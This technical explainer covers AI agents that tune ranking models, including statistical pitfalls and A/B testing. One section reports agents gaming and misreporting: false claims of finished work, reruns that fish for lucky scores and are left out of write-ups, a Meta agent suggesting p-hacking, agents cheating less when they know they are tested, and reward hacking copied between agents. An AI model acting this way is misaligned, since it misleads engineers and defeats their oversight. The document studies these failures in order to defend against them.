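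Agents sometimes misjudge why a training run failed. Gao and colleagues found that A-MLE mistook temporary infrastructure problems for diverging training and gave up on promising candidates, so they extended its retry process to distinguish the two. AgentX does not retry a run after invalid numbers appear, so it could make the same mistake if, for example, a corrupted batch of data caused the invalid numbers. An agent could check for this by training an unchanged baseline on the same data, since a fault in the data would probably affect both models. Li and colleagues' system already trains such a baseline in every round, but does so to measure random variation.

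### A-MLE's capability tests

Gao and colleagues tested the skills behind this work separately, using a small experimental ranking model. The first tier consists of single-step questions about topics such as the model's training settings, its metrics and the infrastructure it runs on. On these questions, the agent with Meta-specific knowledge scored 68%, the general machine-learning agent 16% and the language model alone 8%.

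The specialized agent's lead was largest on questions about changing a job's configuration, where it got every question right and the other two scored below 40%. Part of this lead reflects the choice of questions, since a general model could hardly know the details of Meta's private systems. Even the specialized agent got about a third of the questions wrong overall, so there is good reason to check its work before an expensive run.

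The second tier tests whether an agent can complete a workflow that lasts for hours:

| Task | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Baseline refresh | Retrains the current model on the latest data and reports its metrics |
| Variance test | Trains several identical copies and measures how much their results differ |
| Configuration change | Copies the baseline, makes a change such as doubling a layer's width, trains both versions and compares them |
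| Batch evaluation | Evaluates a set of previously trained models and combines the results |

A-MLE completed all four with what Gao and colleagues call "high reliability". They then changed the language model but kept the same harness and prompts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and later versions, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 averaged completion scores in the high 90s. The other models could not run the workflow at all. They often made up job numbers or failed to wait for results, and some of the weaker ones falsely reported that they had finished.

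Among language models that can run the workflow, better tools and knowledge may well matter more than a better model. The same harness was useless with models that couldn't run it, so Gao and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that the harness matters more than the model's reasoning.

In the third tier, where the agent has to find the best improvement it can, a stressful, competitive prompt helped Claude Sonnet 4.0 but hurt GPT-5. Sonnet's improvement was about 0.026 in root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of a prediction error. Exploration involves luck, so a team would need to repeat each combination of model and prompt several times before relying on such a difference.

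Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, and Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 followed in 2025. All three families now have newer models, including the Claude Opus 4.8 that Li and colleagues used. These newer models may respond to pressure differently.

### KernelEvolve: writing code for the chips

A new architecture can train successfully and still be impossible to launch if one of its operations has no kernel for the chips that serve users. A kernel is a small program that carries out an operation on a particular kind of chip. Standard libraries include kernels for common operations such as multiplying matrices, but Meta's ranking models also use many unusual operations, including more than 200 that prepare the input data.

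*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that writes these kernels for chips from NVIDIA and AMD and for MTIA, Meta's own chips. Optimizing one kernel for one type of chip typically takes an expert two to eight weeks, and the agent does it in hours.

Lacking a kernel for a simple operation can matter more than having a slow kernel for a complicated one, because Meta may have to move part of the calculation to separate servers. In one ads model, preparing the data on separate servers raised the response time for the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds, and it had to stay under 100.

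The agent treats the work as a search. Each candidate kernel *v* gets a score:

$$F(v)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{t_{\text{reference}}}{t_{\text{candidate}}} & \text{if the kernel gives correct results}\\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *t* is the running time, and the reference is an automatically compiled version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. If the reference takes 12 milliseconds, a correct kernel that takes 3 milliseconds scores 4, while a kernel that takes 1 millisecond but gives wrong answers scores 0. The rules forbid the agent from calling an existing library and presenting the result as a new kernel.

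The search works as follows:

1. The system retrieves documents about the operation and the chip.
2. A language model writes several candidates.
3. The system compiles each one, checks its results, measures its speed and looks for the cause of any delay.
4. A selection rule chooses which candidates to develop further.
5. The language model revises them using the measurements, and the cycle repeats until the system reaches its target, stops making progress or runs out of budget.

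The simplest selection rule, greedy search, always develops the fastest candidate so far, so it can miss a slower design with more room to improve. Monte Carlo tree search also tries less-explored candidates, while evolutionary search keeps a varied group of candidates and combines or alters them. The system can also give the language model the history of earlier attempts, or withhold it to encourage a new approach.

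The retrieved documents are especially important for MTIA, Meta's private chips, because public language models were trained on almost no code for them. When a kernel fails to compile because it uses an unknown MTIA command, the system adds the relevant documentation to the next prompt. It also saves every candidate in a database, so a crash does not erase hours of searching. The language models include Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Meta's own models.

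*KernelEvolve* reports these speed-ups, among others:

| Operation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Search of a sparse index, used in retrieval | 1.25× |
| Part of the InterFormer ranking model | 2.5× |
| Part of the WuKong ranking model | 4.0× |
| One-dimensional convolution | 6.5× |
| Shortening sequences of user events | 9.8× |
| Part of a normalization step in training, on MTIA | 17× |

Making one operation faster speeds up the whole model only in proportion to that operation's share of the running time. If an operation accounts for 5% of the running time, making it 17 times faster makes the model only about 5% faster overall.

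The gains for entire models are therefore more informative. Meta reported in a 2026 post that KernelEvolve's kernels let Andromeda, an ads model, handle over 60% more work on NVIDIA chips than a version that already used optimized kernels. Another ads model trained over 25% faster on MTIA. On KernelBench, a public set of 250 problems, every kernel the agent produced was correct and faster than the PyTorch reference.

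## Telling real offline gains from noise and false reports

When a training run ends, the agent has a score for its candidate on logged data. In a mature ranking model, useful gains are so small that gains of the same size can appear by chance, especially when an agent tests hundreds of candidates. The agent may also misreport what happened. A team has to rule out both problems before testing a candidate on live traffic.

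### How much two runs of the same model differ

Running the same training code twice on the same data produces two slightly different models. A random seed determines the starting weights and often the order of the examples, and small rounding differences build up when many processors share the work.

To measure this variation, a team can train several identical copies of the baseline, as Meta's A-MLE does in its variance test. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the copies' scores, and the team trains the baseline and the candidate *n* times each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

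$$\text{SE}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Suppose *σ* is 0.0003 in normalized entropy and the candidate's average is better by 0.0005.

| Runs of each model | Standard error | Gain in standard errors | Chance that a useless candidate does this well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00042 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.00030 | 1.7 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.00021 | 2.4 | 0.9% |
| 8 | 0.00015 | 3.3 | 0.04% |

Repeating every experiment would take a lot of compute. A run of Meta's search-suggestion model used well over 200 GPU-hours, so running the baseline and one candidate four times each would take around 2,000 GPU-hours.

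Gao and colleagues found that A-MLE sometimes promoted candidates based on a single seed, even when the results varied enough to call for another run. They added a rule that automatically starts a new run when the variation exceeds a threshold. They report that this "materially reduced" the problem, but give no figures.

Kuaishou's *AgentX* uses a stricter rule when it tests parts of published models. It accepts a part as effective only if AUC rises in at least 24 of 32 experiments. If the experiments were independent coin tosses, a useless part would pass about 0.35% of the time. The real chance is higher if the experiments share a baseline score, because a baseline run that scored low by chance would make all 32 look better.

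### Comparing with a baseline that keeps changing

The baseline also changes as engineers retrain it on newer data and launch other improvements. This invented example measures normalized entropy on the same evaluation data throughout.

| Comparison | Baseline | Candidate | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline trained on data through January, candidate through March | 0.8000 | 0.7980 | 0.0020 |
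| Both trained through March | 0.7985 | 0.7980 | 0.0005 |
| Both trained through March, after another team's launch | 0.7965 | 0.7964 | 0.0001 |

Three-quarters of the gain in the first row comes from newer data, which would have helped the baseline just as much. A-MLE avoids counting that kind of gain by testing significance against a rolling baseline instead of a frozen copy.

The failure in the last row is harder to prevent. The candidate's gain was real, but the other team's change had already captured most of it. Gao and colleagues report that baseline refreshes sometimes erased A-MLE's wins in this way, and that the rolling baseline reduced the problem without eliminating it. The production model may change while a candidate is in training and review, which can take days. Retraining the candidate on top of the latest baseline just before the final decision would catch most such cases.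 The problem may get worse as agents speed up launches, since each launch changes the baseline for every candidate still in progress.

A-MLE also breaks each result down by segment, as engineers do by hand. Suppose log loss falls by 0.001 on 95% of ad views but rises by 0.010 on the 5% that come from new advertisers. The average still improves by 0.00045.

However, checking many segments creates false alarms. If a change has no effect and a team tests 20 independent segments at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to get worse. Small segments are also noisy, and one with 1% of the data has about ten times the sampling error of the whole dataset. A team can limit false alarms by choosing a few important segments in advance and checking any apparent decline on new data.

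### Fifty false winners in a thousand

If an agent tests 1,000 useless candidates with a one-sided 5% threshold, about 50 will appear to win by chance. The best one's measured gain is expected to be about 3.2 standard errors above zero. In a single planned test, a useless candidate would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing that well.

Meta's search-suggestion campaign may have accepted many changes because of noise. Li and colleagues set the acceptance threshold at 0.0005, the average difference between comparison runs. If those were runs of the same model and the differences follow a normal distribution, a useless candidate would pass about 21% of the time. If all 1,097 candidates were useless, about 230 would pass, and the campaign accepted 325. Some candidates were probably harmful and therefore less likely to pass, so the number of false acceptances may be lower. The roughly seven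 candidates in a round also shared one comparison run, so if that run did badly by chance, all of them could look good.

In a separate study in *AgentX*, agents combined ideas from published papers into new models, and 104 of 180 completed runs beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's ranking model on public datasets. If any higher score counted as a win, 180 models only as good as the simplified one would have produced about 90 wins by chance. Kuaishou tested 22 of the models live, and five had positive results.

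The Bonferroni correction, one of several ways to correct for multiple tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 candidates, each must pass at 0.005% instead of 5%. This makes even one false winner unlikely, but it also rejects many real improvements.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false winners among the accepted candidates. It calculates a p-value for each candidate, which is the chance that a useless change would score at least as well, and sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest *k* for which

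$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and accepts the first *k* candidates. Here *q* is the share of false winners that the team will tolerate.

A third approach is to screen candidates with a loose threshold and then rerun those that pass. The table compares these methods for 1,000 candidates, assuming that 50 are real improvements of three standard errors and the other 950 have no effect.

| Rule | Real improvements accepted | Useless changes accepted | Extra candidate runs |
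|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold | 46 | 48 | 0 |
| Bonferroni | 9 | Almost always 0 | 0 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, *q* = 10% | 31 | 3 | 0 |
| 5% threshold, then a second test of the winners at 5% | 42 | 2 | About 93 |

Rerunning the winners works best here and adds only about 9% to the number of candidate runs. It also gives a fairer estimate of each gain, provided the team uses only the second result. The first result is too high on average because the agent selected candidates for their high scores.

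All of these methods need a complete record of what the agent tried. If it tests 1,000 changes but reports only the best 20, correcting for 20 tests will leave far too many false winners.

### Reused evaluation data

The second test needs new data as well as new seeds. Even if an agent never trains on the evaluation data, it chooses changes by their scores on that data. After many rounds, its choices can start to fit peculiarities of the period the data covers, such as a holiday or one very popular video. Retesting the winning changes with new seeds on the same data leaves those peculiarities in place.

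Ranking teams can get new data easily because their logs grow every day. A team could divide its data like this:

| Logs | Use |
|---|---|
| Through May 31 | Training |
| June 1–7 | Scores that the agent sees in every round |
| June 8–14 | One final test of the best candidates, with the data hidden from the agent |

Once the agent uses detailed results from the final test to revise its candidate, the June 8–14 data is no longer independent. The team can then add that week to the search data and use a later week for the next final test.

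### Information from the future

A score can also be wrong because of leakage, which means the model had information in testing that it would not have with real users. Suppose a hotel-ranking model uses the number of bookings each person made in the past 30 days, which a program calculates every night. If the training data combines a morning click with that night's total, the total may include the booking the model is supposed to predict. The model will look excellent offline, but it won't have that information when a real user searches.

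Splitting the logs at random instead of by date can cause a milder form of the same problem, because the team may train the model on Friday's bookings and then test it on Wednesday's clicks.

An agent that searches for the highest score is especially likely to choose a leaky input, because such an input can produce a larger gain than almost any legitimate change. On a model like Meta's, where a month of search improved normalized entropy by less than 0.025, an improvement of 0.05 from one new input would be suspicious. A better safeguard than looking for suspicious gains is to save each input exactly as the live system had it when it showed the item, and to train and test on those saved values.

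An agent may also solve an evaluation task with information it was not supposed to have, which the US standards agency NIST calls "solution contamination". YouTube's reward persona, for example, can query user logs. If its queries included the evaluation dates, it could design a reward to fit the evaluation data, so the database should block those dates.

Conversions create the opposite problem, because some may not have happened yet when the logs are collected. Suppose 2% of hotel clicks eventually lead to a booking, but only half of those bookings are made within a day. The table compares two simple models, each of which gives every click the same chance of a booking.

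| Prediction | Log loss after one day | Log loss once all bookings have arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (correct) | 0.059 | 0.098 |
| 1% (too low) | 0.056 | 0.102 |

After one day, the worse model has the lower loss. A team can avoid this by evaluating models only on clicks whose booking period has ended, although that data is older.

### When the agent's report is wrong

The production papers document some false reports. In A-MLE, for example, weaker language models incorrectly reported that they had finished. Gao and colleagues list five recurring failures, none of which is deliberate manipulation of a metric. Its absence from the list is only weak evidence that it did not occur, because a successfully manipulated result would look like a good candidate.

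The closest evidence on deliberate manipulation comes from Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a training method. Owen and Bye report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 struggled to make progress, then reran nearly identical training runs to benefit from random variation. In the transcripts, both models recognized that this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own.

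A ranking agent could do the same thing. The best of ten copies of an unchanged model is expected to score about 1.5 standard deviations better than the average copy. With the *σ* of 0.0003 used earlier, that is an apparent gain of 0.00046. Epoch's study covers only one task, so it can't show how often ranking agents would try this. Software that fixes the number of runs for each candidate and averages all the results would prevent it.

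Broader tests show large differences between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a forbidden boundary. One agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The Claude and Grok figures in this table come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

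| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These results are a good reason to consider honesty when choosing a model for a ranking agent, but they don't predict how often the model would cheat at that work, because cheating rates depend heavily on the task. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 tie in Gray Swan's tests, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on another benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10%.

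Tests may also understate cheating in real work. In one environment, peralice added a sentence telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. Fable 5.2 also misstated the numbers its code used, by enough to matter, and an engineer who read only its summary would miss the discrepancy.

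Asking the agent whether it followed the rules is not a reliable check either. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports on cybersecurity tests of five models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). When testers asked the models about their cheating afterward, the models called it wrong less than half the time. AISI used another language model to look for cheating in the records of each agent's actions, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases. The opportunities to cheat differ between cybersecurity tests and ranking work, but an agent's false account of its own work could do harm in either.

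Cheating can also spread when agents share records. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents were also given a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

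Production agents also read shared histories, including lists of failures, so they could copy a cheat that was left there as a warning. Vaid's agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which probably encouraged cheating. A ranking team could reduce the risk of copying by keeping candidates that cheated out of the history that agents read.

Even a low rate of false reports matters, because most false reports are of wins. If an agent falsely reports wins for 10 of 1,000 candidates and correctly reports wins for another 50, one in six reported wins is false.

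### Taking the measurements away from the agent

The most direct defense against false reports is not to rely on the agent's account. In *AgentX*, a language model may make judgments, but ordinary code has to produce every objective fact. A fixed program submits the training job, waits for it to finish and extracts the AUC from the raw log by searching for a text pattern, so the agent cannot invent or misreport the score.

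Fixed code can still report a misleading number. If an agent could make the evaluation code skip difficult examples, the program would correctly copy an AUC that meant very little. The evaluation code therefore has to be outside the files the agent may change. Parsers also make mistakes. In AgentX's work on ranking rules, 5% of coding failures were log-reading errors that looked like bugs in the code.

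A stronger protection is to have a separate process rebuild the candidate from its saved code, train it with a new seed and score it on data the agent cannot access. This would expose invented results and most lucky ones. It would miss a leaky input if the rebuilt model used the same faulty data, so the team would still need to check when each input became available.

### AgentX's test of the claimed mechanism

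AgentX also checks whether a model improved for the reason that the agent gave. Before training, the agent has to explain how its change should work and name measurements that would show whether it did. The process then has five steps:

1. The agent records its explanation, with healthy and unhealthy values for each measurement.
2. A checker confirms that the code matches the plan and logs every named measurement. The agent gets up to three attempts.
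3. A fixed program trains the model and reads its AUC.
4. A reviewing agent compares the log with the explanation and marks each part as verified, broken or unclear.
5. Ordinary code marks the cause as clear only if every part is verified.

One experiment added a gate from a published paper, which multiplies the model's internal signal *x* by a learned factor:

$$\text{output}=x\cdot\tanh(Vx)$$

AgentX did not record the 0.0003 rise in AUC as a gain, because the gate's measured activity stayed near zero throughout training. A system that looked only at the score would have recorded a success. The starting values of *V* made *Vx* almost zero, and because tanh(0) is zero, hardly any of the signal got through. If *Vx* were 0.01, the gate would pass about 1% of *x*. The near-zero gate also blocked the feedback that *V* needed to learn.

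The agent then changed the formula to

$$\text{output}=x\cdot\bigl(1+\tanh(Vx)\bigr)$$

Now a *Vx* of 0.01 lets about 101% of the signal through, so the model can start training with the signal almost unchanged. AUC rose by 0.0022, and the reviewing agent verified every part of the explanation.

Here the test found a bug that a positive score had hidden, and fixing it produced a gain seven times as large. Repeat runs are still needed, because a gate may open as planned while AUC rises by luck. Step 4 also depends on a language model's judgment, and the rule can hold back a useful change if the agent guessed its cause wrongly. AgentX stores the verdict on the result separately from the verdict on its cause, so engineers can at least tell these cases apart.

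### Simulated users as an extra check

Offline metrics show how well a model predicts past behavior, but not why a person might dislike its recommendations. *Self-EvolveRec* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to simulate users and look for these reasons. Each simulated user has a real person's history and a description of how active that person is and how conventional and varied their tastes are. It reads a list of recommendations and writes criticisms, such as that the list contains expensive electronics when the user wanted cheap accessories. A coding agent uses a summary of these criticisms to revise the recommender.

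A second tool examines the model directly, for example by checking whether it represents different items in nearly the same way. The agent can update this tool as the model changes.

The table shows results on two Amazon datasets, both starting from the same recommender. The model ranks the item a person chose next against 99 others picked at random. The score, NDCG@5, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when that item appears nearer the top of the first five.

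| Feedback to the agent | CDs | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.3610 | 0.2508 |
| Score and model diagnostics | 0.3676 | 0.2515 |
| Score and simulated users | 0.3751 | 0.2573 |
| All three | 0.3789 | 0.2584 |
| All three, with diagnostics that the agent updates | 0.3865 | 0.2600 |

Feedback from simulated users improved the score by 3.9% on CDs and 2.6% on electronics. The score uses real people's choices, so simulated users could not have raised it just by approving of the new lists. This is evidence that their criticisms can help an agent find improvements, but not that they can judge which of two good models real people would prefer.

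Kim and colleagues also tested how well the simulated users predict real choices. Asked to pick a person's next item from 20, the simulated users were right 34.7% of the time for CDs and 22.4% for electronics. NCF, a simple recommender, scored 28.8% and 21.9%, and random guessing would score 5%. The simulated users therefore reflect people's tastes to some extent, but on electronics they were barely better than a basic model. They are unlikely to detect a gain of a fraction of a percent in a mature production system.

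Their criticisms can also be wrong. The person's history supported 84–89% of the interests they mentioned, depending on the dataset. They sometimes objected that several items by the same artist were repetitive, even though a fan might want them all.

As a further check, Kim and colleagues had two outside simulators, Agent4Rec and PUB, rate the finished recommenders. On CDs, average satisfaction rose from 4.61 to 5.05 out of 10 with Agent4Rec and from 4.63 to 4.91 with PUB. PUB's result is more independent, because the simulated users that guided the agent had personality traits taken from Agent4Rec. But both simulators use language models to play the users, and these simulated users may share tastes that real people lack. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that only A/B tests with real people can fully confirm the improvements.

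For now, simulated users seem better suited to spotting obvious faults than to choosing the best candidate. A company could test whether to rely on them more by showing them recommendations from past candidates and comparing their ratings with those candidates' live test results.

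## Testing on live users and launching

A candidate that passes repeated offline tests still has to pass an A/B test. Agents can produce candidates much faster than a platform can test them on real users, because detecting a typical gain takes tens of millions of people and some effects take weeks to appear.

### YouTube's online agent

At YouTube, one agent invents candidates and another tests them on live traffic. The second agent runs once a day, and Wang and colleagues divide its work into five phases:

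1. **Selection.** The agent ranks the configurations in the Experiment Journal by how well it expects them to do with real users, considering live results as well as offline scores. The top *K* get live traffic.
2. **Model training.** It trains each newly chosen configuration and checks that training converges and that the weights are saved.
3. **Live experiment.** It assigns users to the new models.
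4. **Metric collection.** It adds the online results to the journal for the next day's decisions.
5. **Cleanup.** It ends the experiments of candidates that have fallen out of the top *K* and frees their machines.

Suppose *K* is 3 and candidates A, B and C are running. If the next day's ranking is A, D, B, the agent trains D, keeps A and B running, and shuts down C. This reserves traffic for the most promising candidates, but C may be shut down only because D looks better before being tested on live users. A change whose benefits build slowly is especially likely to be shut down too early.

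The selection prompt does not specify whether its guardrail limits, such as the 1% cap on one metric, apply to the measured change or to the top of its confidence interval. If the metric rises by 0.8%, plus or minus 0.5 percentage points, the measured change is within the limit but the true rise could be 1.3%. A language model can also fail to follow an instruction, so enforcing the same caps in ordinary code would be safer.

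### How many users a test needs

*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) gives a common rule of thumb for the number of users in each arm of a test:

$$n=\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\theta^2}$$

Here *σ* is the metric's standard deviation across users and *θ* is the smallest effect the team wants to detect. The 16 is rounded from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *θ*. The table assumes a metric, such as watch time, whose standard deviation equals its mean.

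| Change to detect | Users needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 160,000 |
| 0.5% | 640,000 |
| 0.1% | 16 million |
| 0.05% | 64 million |
| 0.01% | 1.6 billion |

YouTube's gains on its site-wide metric are mostly around 0.05%, and reliably detecting a change that small takes about 64 million users in each arm of a test. A platform with two billion users has enough for 31 such arms. If one arm is a shared control group and each test lasts two weeks, the platform can test 15 candidates a week, far fewer than the 100 or so experiments YouTube's agents can run. An app with 20 million users could not reliably detect a change smaller than about 0.13%, even if it put all of them in one test.

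Companies can run more tests by putting the same user in several at once, provided the tests change unrelated parts of the system. This doesn't help with testing different versions of one ranking model, because each request can use only one version.

The statistical method CUPED reduces the number of users a test needs by adjusting each user's result for their earlier behavior. If behavior before and during the test has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance falls to 1 − *ρ*² times its original value. With a correlation of 0.7, detecting a 0.05% change takes about 33 million users per arm instead of 64 million.

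Running a test for longer can have limited benefit because the variance of some metrics levels off after about two weeks, according to *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015).

In the A/B Agent tests at Kuaishou, Jiang and colleagues collected too little data because they ran each of the agent's five strategies for only one or two days. The first raised sales by 1.123%, with a confidence interval from −3.38% to 5.62%, so the agent could learn very little from it. The fifth raised sales by 4.829%, compared with 2.679% for a strategy that experts had tuned for 14 days. This 2.15-point difference is smaller than its margin of error, which is about 3.8 percentage points if the tests were independent, though Jiang and colleagues present it as a win for the agent. A two-day test also misses most of the week, and people may shop differently on weekends.

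### Looking at the results before the test ends

The usual 5% false-positive rate applies only if the team looks at the results once, at a time it chose in advance. If it checks repeatedly and stops as soon as a result is significant, a useless change is more likely to look like an improvement.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
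| 20 | 25% |

An agent that reads the metrics every day can easily check a test ten times. Declaring a win early increases the risk of a false positive, but a team can offset this by using a stricter threshold at each check. With ten checks, requiring a p-value below about 0.01 each time keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%. Ending a test early because the candidate is doing badly does not create false wins, though it can discard a good change that had an unlucky start.

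Agents also make it easy to search the results for something positive. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta agent that retrieves and diagnoses test results for employees. In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, such as dropping days with unfavorable results. Some employees got its help by asking whether any seven-day period was significant, or whether there was a valid reason to remove a particular date. If a change has no effect, a 28-day test still has a 19% chance of showing a significant result, in either direction, in at least one of its four separate weeks. Checking overlapping seven-day periods as well raises that chance.

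Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions added afterward, and tests extended after someone has seen the results. Daley and colleagues still want the agent to look anywhere when it is debugging. In one case, the agent took ten minutes to discover that a metric was being counted twice on days when experiment versions changed, which would otherwise have taken a day to resolve. But they argue that launch decisions should depend on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed before the test. The same rule would suit an agent that runs its own tests.

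Even properly run tests produce many false wins when most of the changes tested have no effect. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) cites an analysis of nearly 5,000 effects from experiments on the testing platform Optimizely. About 70% of the changes had no real effect, and 18–25% of the results that were significant at the 5% level were false positives.

### When test groups affect each other

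An A/B test assumes that the new model does not affect people in the control group. Tests of recommenders often violate this assumption because the new model and the control model keep learning from the same pool of user data during the test. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

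Suppose a new model recommends a larger share of recently published videos. This directly lowers watch time by 0.2%, but if everyone used the model, the resulting data would improve recommendations enough to add 1%. Launching it would therefore raise watch time by 0.8%. In a test that gives each model half the users, however, both models learn from the new data, and each gains perhaps 0.5%. Because both gain equally, the team measures only the 0.2% drop and wrongly rejects the new model.

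Brennan and colleagues found evidence of this in a real test that assigned whole countries to one of two algorithms, with the treatment algorithm promoting recent content. Viewers in control countries engaged more with recent content if their country's viewing overlapped more with that of treated countries, apparently because the control algorithm had learned from the treated countries' data.

Their theory and simulations compare three ways to reduce the bias:

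| Design | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Data diversion | Each model learns only from its own group | Less data can weaken one model more than the other |
| Cluster randomization | Similar users go into the same group | Influence still leaks between imperfect clusters |
| User-corpus co-diversion | The test splits the items as well as the users | Each model has fewer items to recommend |

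*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) points out that completely isolating the data of each model in a test is often infeasible. Sharing data is likely to be a bigger problem when an agent runs many small tests. A candidate model with 5% of users learns mostly from data that other models generated, so its test results may poorly predict how it would perform when all the data came from its own choices.

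### Effects that take weeks to appear

People may also click on a new kind of recommendation simply because it is unfamiliar. Suppose a change has a lasting effect of −0.05% on watch time, plus a novelty effect of +0.30% that halves every week.

| Week | Total effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.25% |
| 2 | +0.10% |
| 3 | +0.03% |
| 4 | −0.01% |
| Long run | −0.05% |

A two-week test would measure an average gain of about 0.18%, which would support launching a change that eventually does harm. Facebook's ranking formula without its clickbait term also helped at first and did harm later, over a much longer period. To detect such reversals, a company has to keep a small group of users on the old version for months after launch.

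Few of the agent papers report results from such groups. Tencent's RecSys Factory, for example, takes its live results from each business team's own testing system and leaves those teams to handle novelty effects. Ao and colleagues report gains of 10–31% and 14–45% across groups of users in one business, but give no confidence intervals for the individual groups.

### What YouTube's agents launched

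The table gives the live results of YouTube's optimizer and architecture changes, with 95% confidence intervals. "NS" means not statistically significant. The last two changes are on the second surface, and the others are on the main one.

| Change | YouTube-wide metric | Metric for the surface |
|---|---|---|
| RMSprop optimizer | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Training 4 times faster | −0.01% (−0.05 to 0.03) NS | +0.06% (−0.02 to 0.13) NS |
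| Training a further 2 times faster | +0.01% (−0.03 to 0.05) NS | +0.09% (0.04 to 0.15) |
| Gated paths (the two-branch design) | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Revised gates | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) NS | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| FTRL optimizer | +0.03% (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.16% (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Wide & Deep architecture | +0.08% (0.04 to 0.13) | +1.10% (0.98 to 1.22) |

RMSprop replaced the optimizer Adagrad, which divides each training step by a running total of all past changes. That total only grows, so the steps keep shrinking. RMSprop uses an average that favors recent changes, so the model can keep adapting as people's behavior shifts.

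The agent made training eight times faster overall by adjusting the batch size, the number of passes through the data and the optimizer's settings. The aim was to save time without harming users, so a result near zero is a good one. For the fourfold speed-up, the intervals rule out a loss of more than about 0.05% on the YouTube-wide metric and 0.02% on the surface metric. Faster training also lets the agents try more candidates on the same machines.

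The revised gates use a different mathematical function and a step that keeps the model's internal signals in a steady range. They improved the surface metric, but there is no evidence that they helped YouTube as a whole. The surface may have gained partly by drawing attention from other parts of the site. That could also partly explain why the Wide & Deep model gained 1.10% on its own surface but 0.08% across YouTube, although a small surface would have a limited effect on the total anyway.

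The gated-path result on the surface metric is about four standard errors above zero, so it is very unlikely to be luck, even if it was the best of a few hundred live tests. The smaller YouTube-wide gains are less certain because Wang and colleagues do not report how many live tests failed.

Wang and colleagues compared the agents' improvements with manual launches on the main surface over the previous six months. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the manual launches on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the surface metric. A typical manual launch would beat 50%, so the agents' changes were somewhat better. But the comparison includes only changes that succeeded. If the agents needed five times as many live tests as people did to find each one, they used far more traffic for a modest advantage. Some manual launches may also have had purposes other than improving these metrics,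 such as fixing a fault.

### AgentX's evaluation agent

Kuaishou runs many experiments at once, so the evaluation agent in *AgentX* first assigns a new test to the right part of the business and reserves blocks of users that no conflicting test is using. It splits people by user ID where possible and by device if they are not logged in. If several blocks are available, it chooses ones whose users behaved similarly before the test.

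The agent can change only approved parameters. A new configuration first goes through a limited release for a minimum period, and the rollout expands only if monitoring finds no instability. This step protects users from crashes and similar faults, but it is too short to show whether people like the new recommendations.

The agent then analyzes the results with CUPED if it has enough history. Otherwise, it compares how much each group changed after the test began, or simply compares the groups directly. It reaches one of three verdicts:

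- **Keep:** the main metric improved significantly and by at least a minimum amount, with no unacceptable harm elsewhere.
- **Extend:** the test needs more data.
- **Discard:** the change isn't worth launching.

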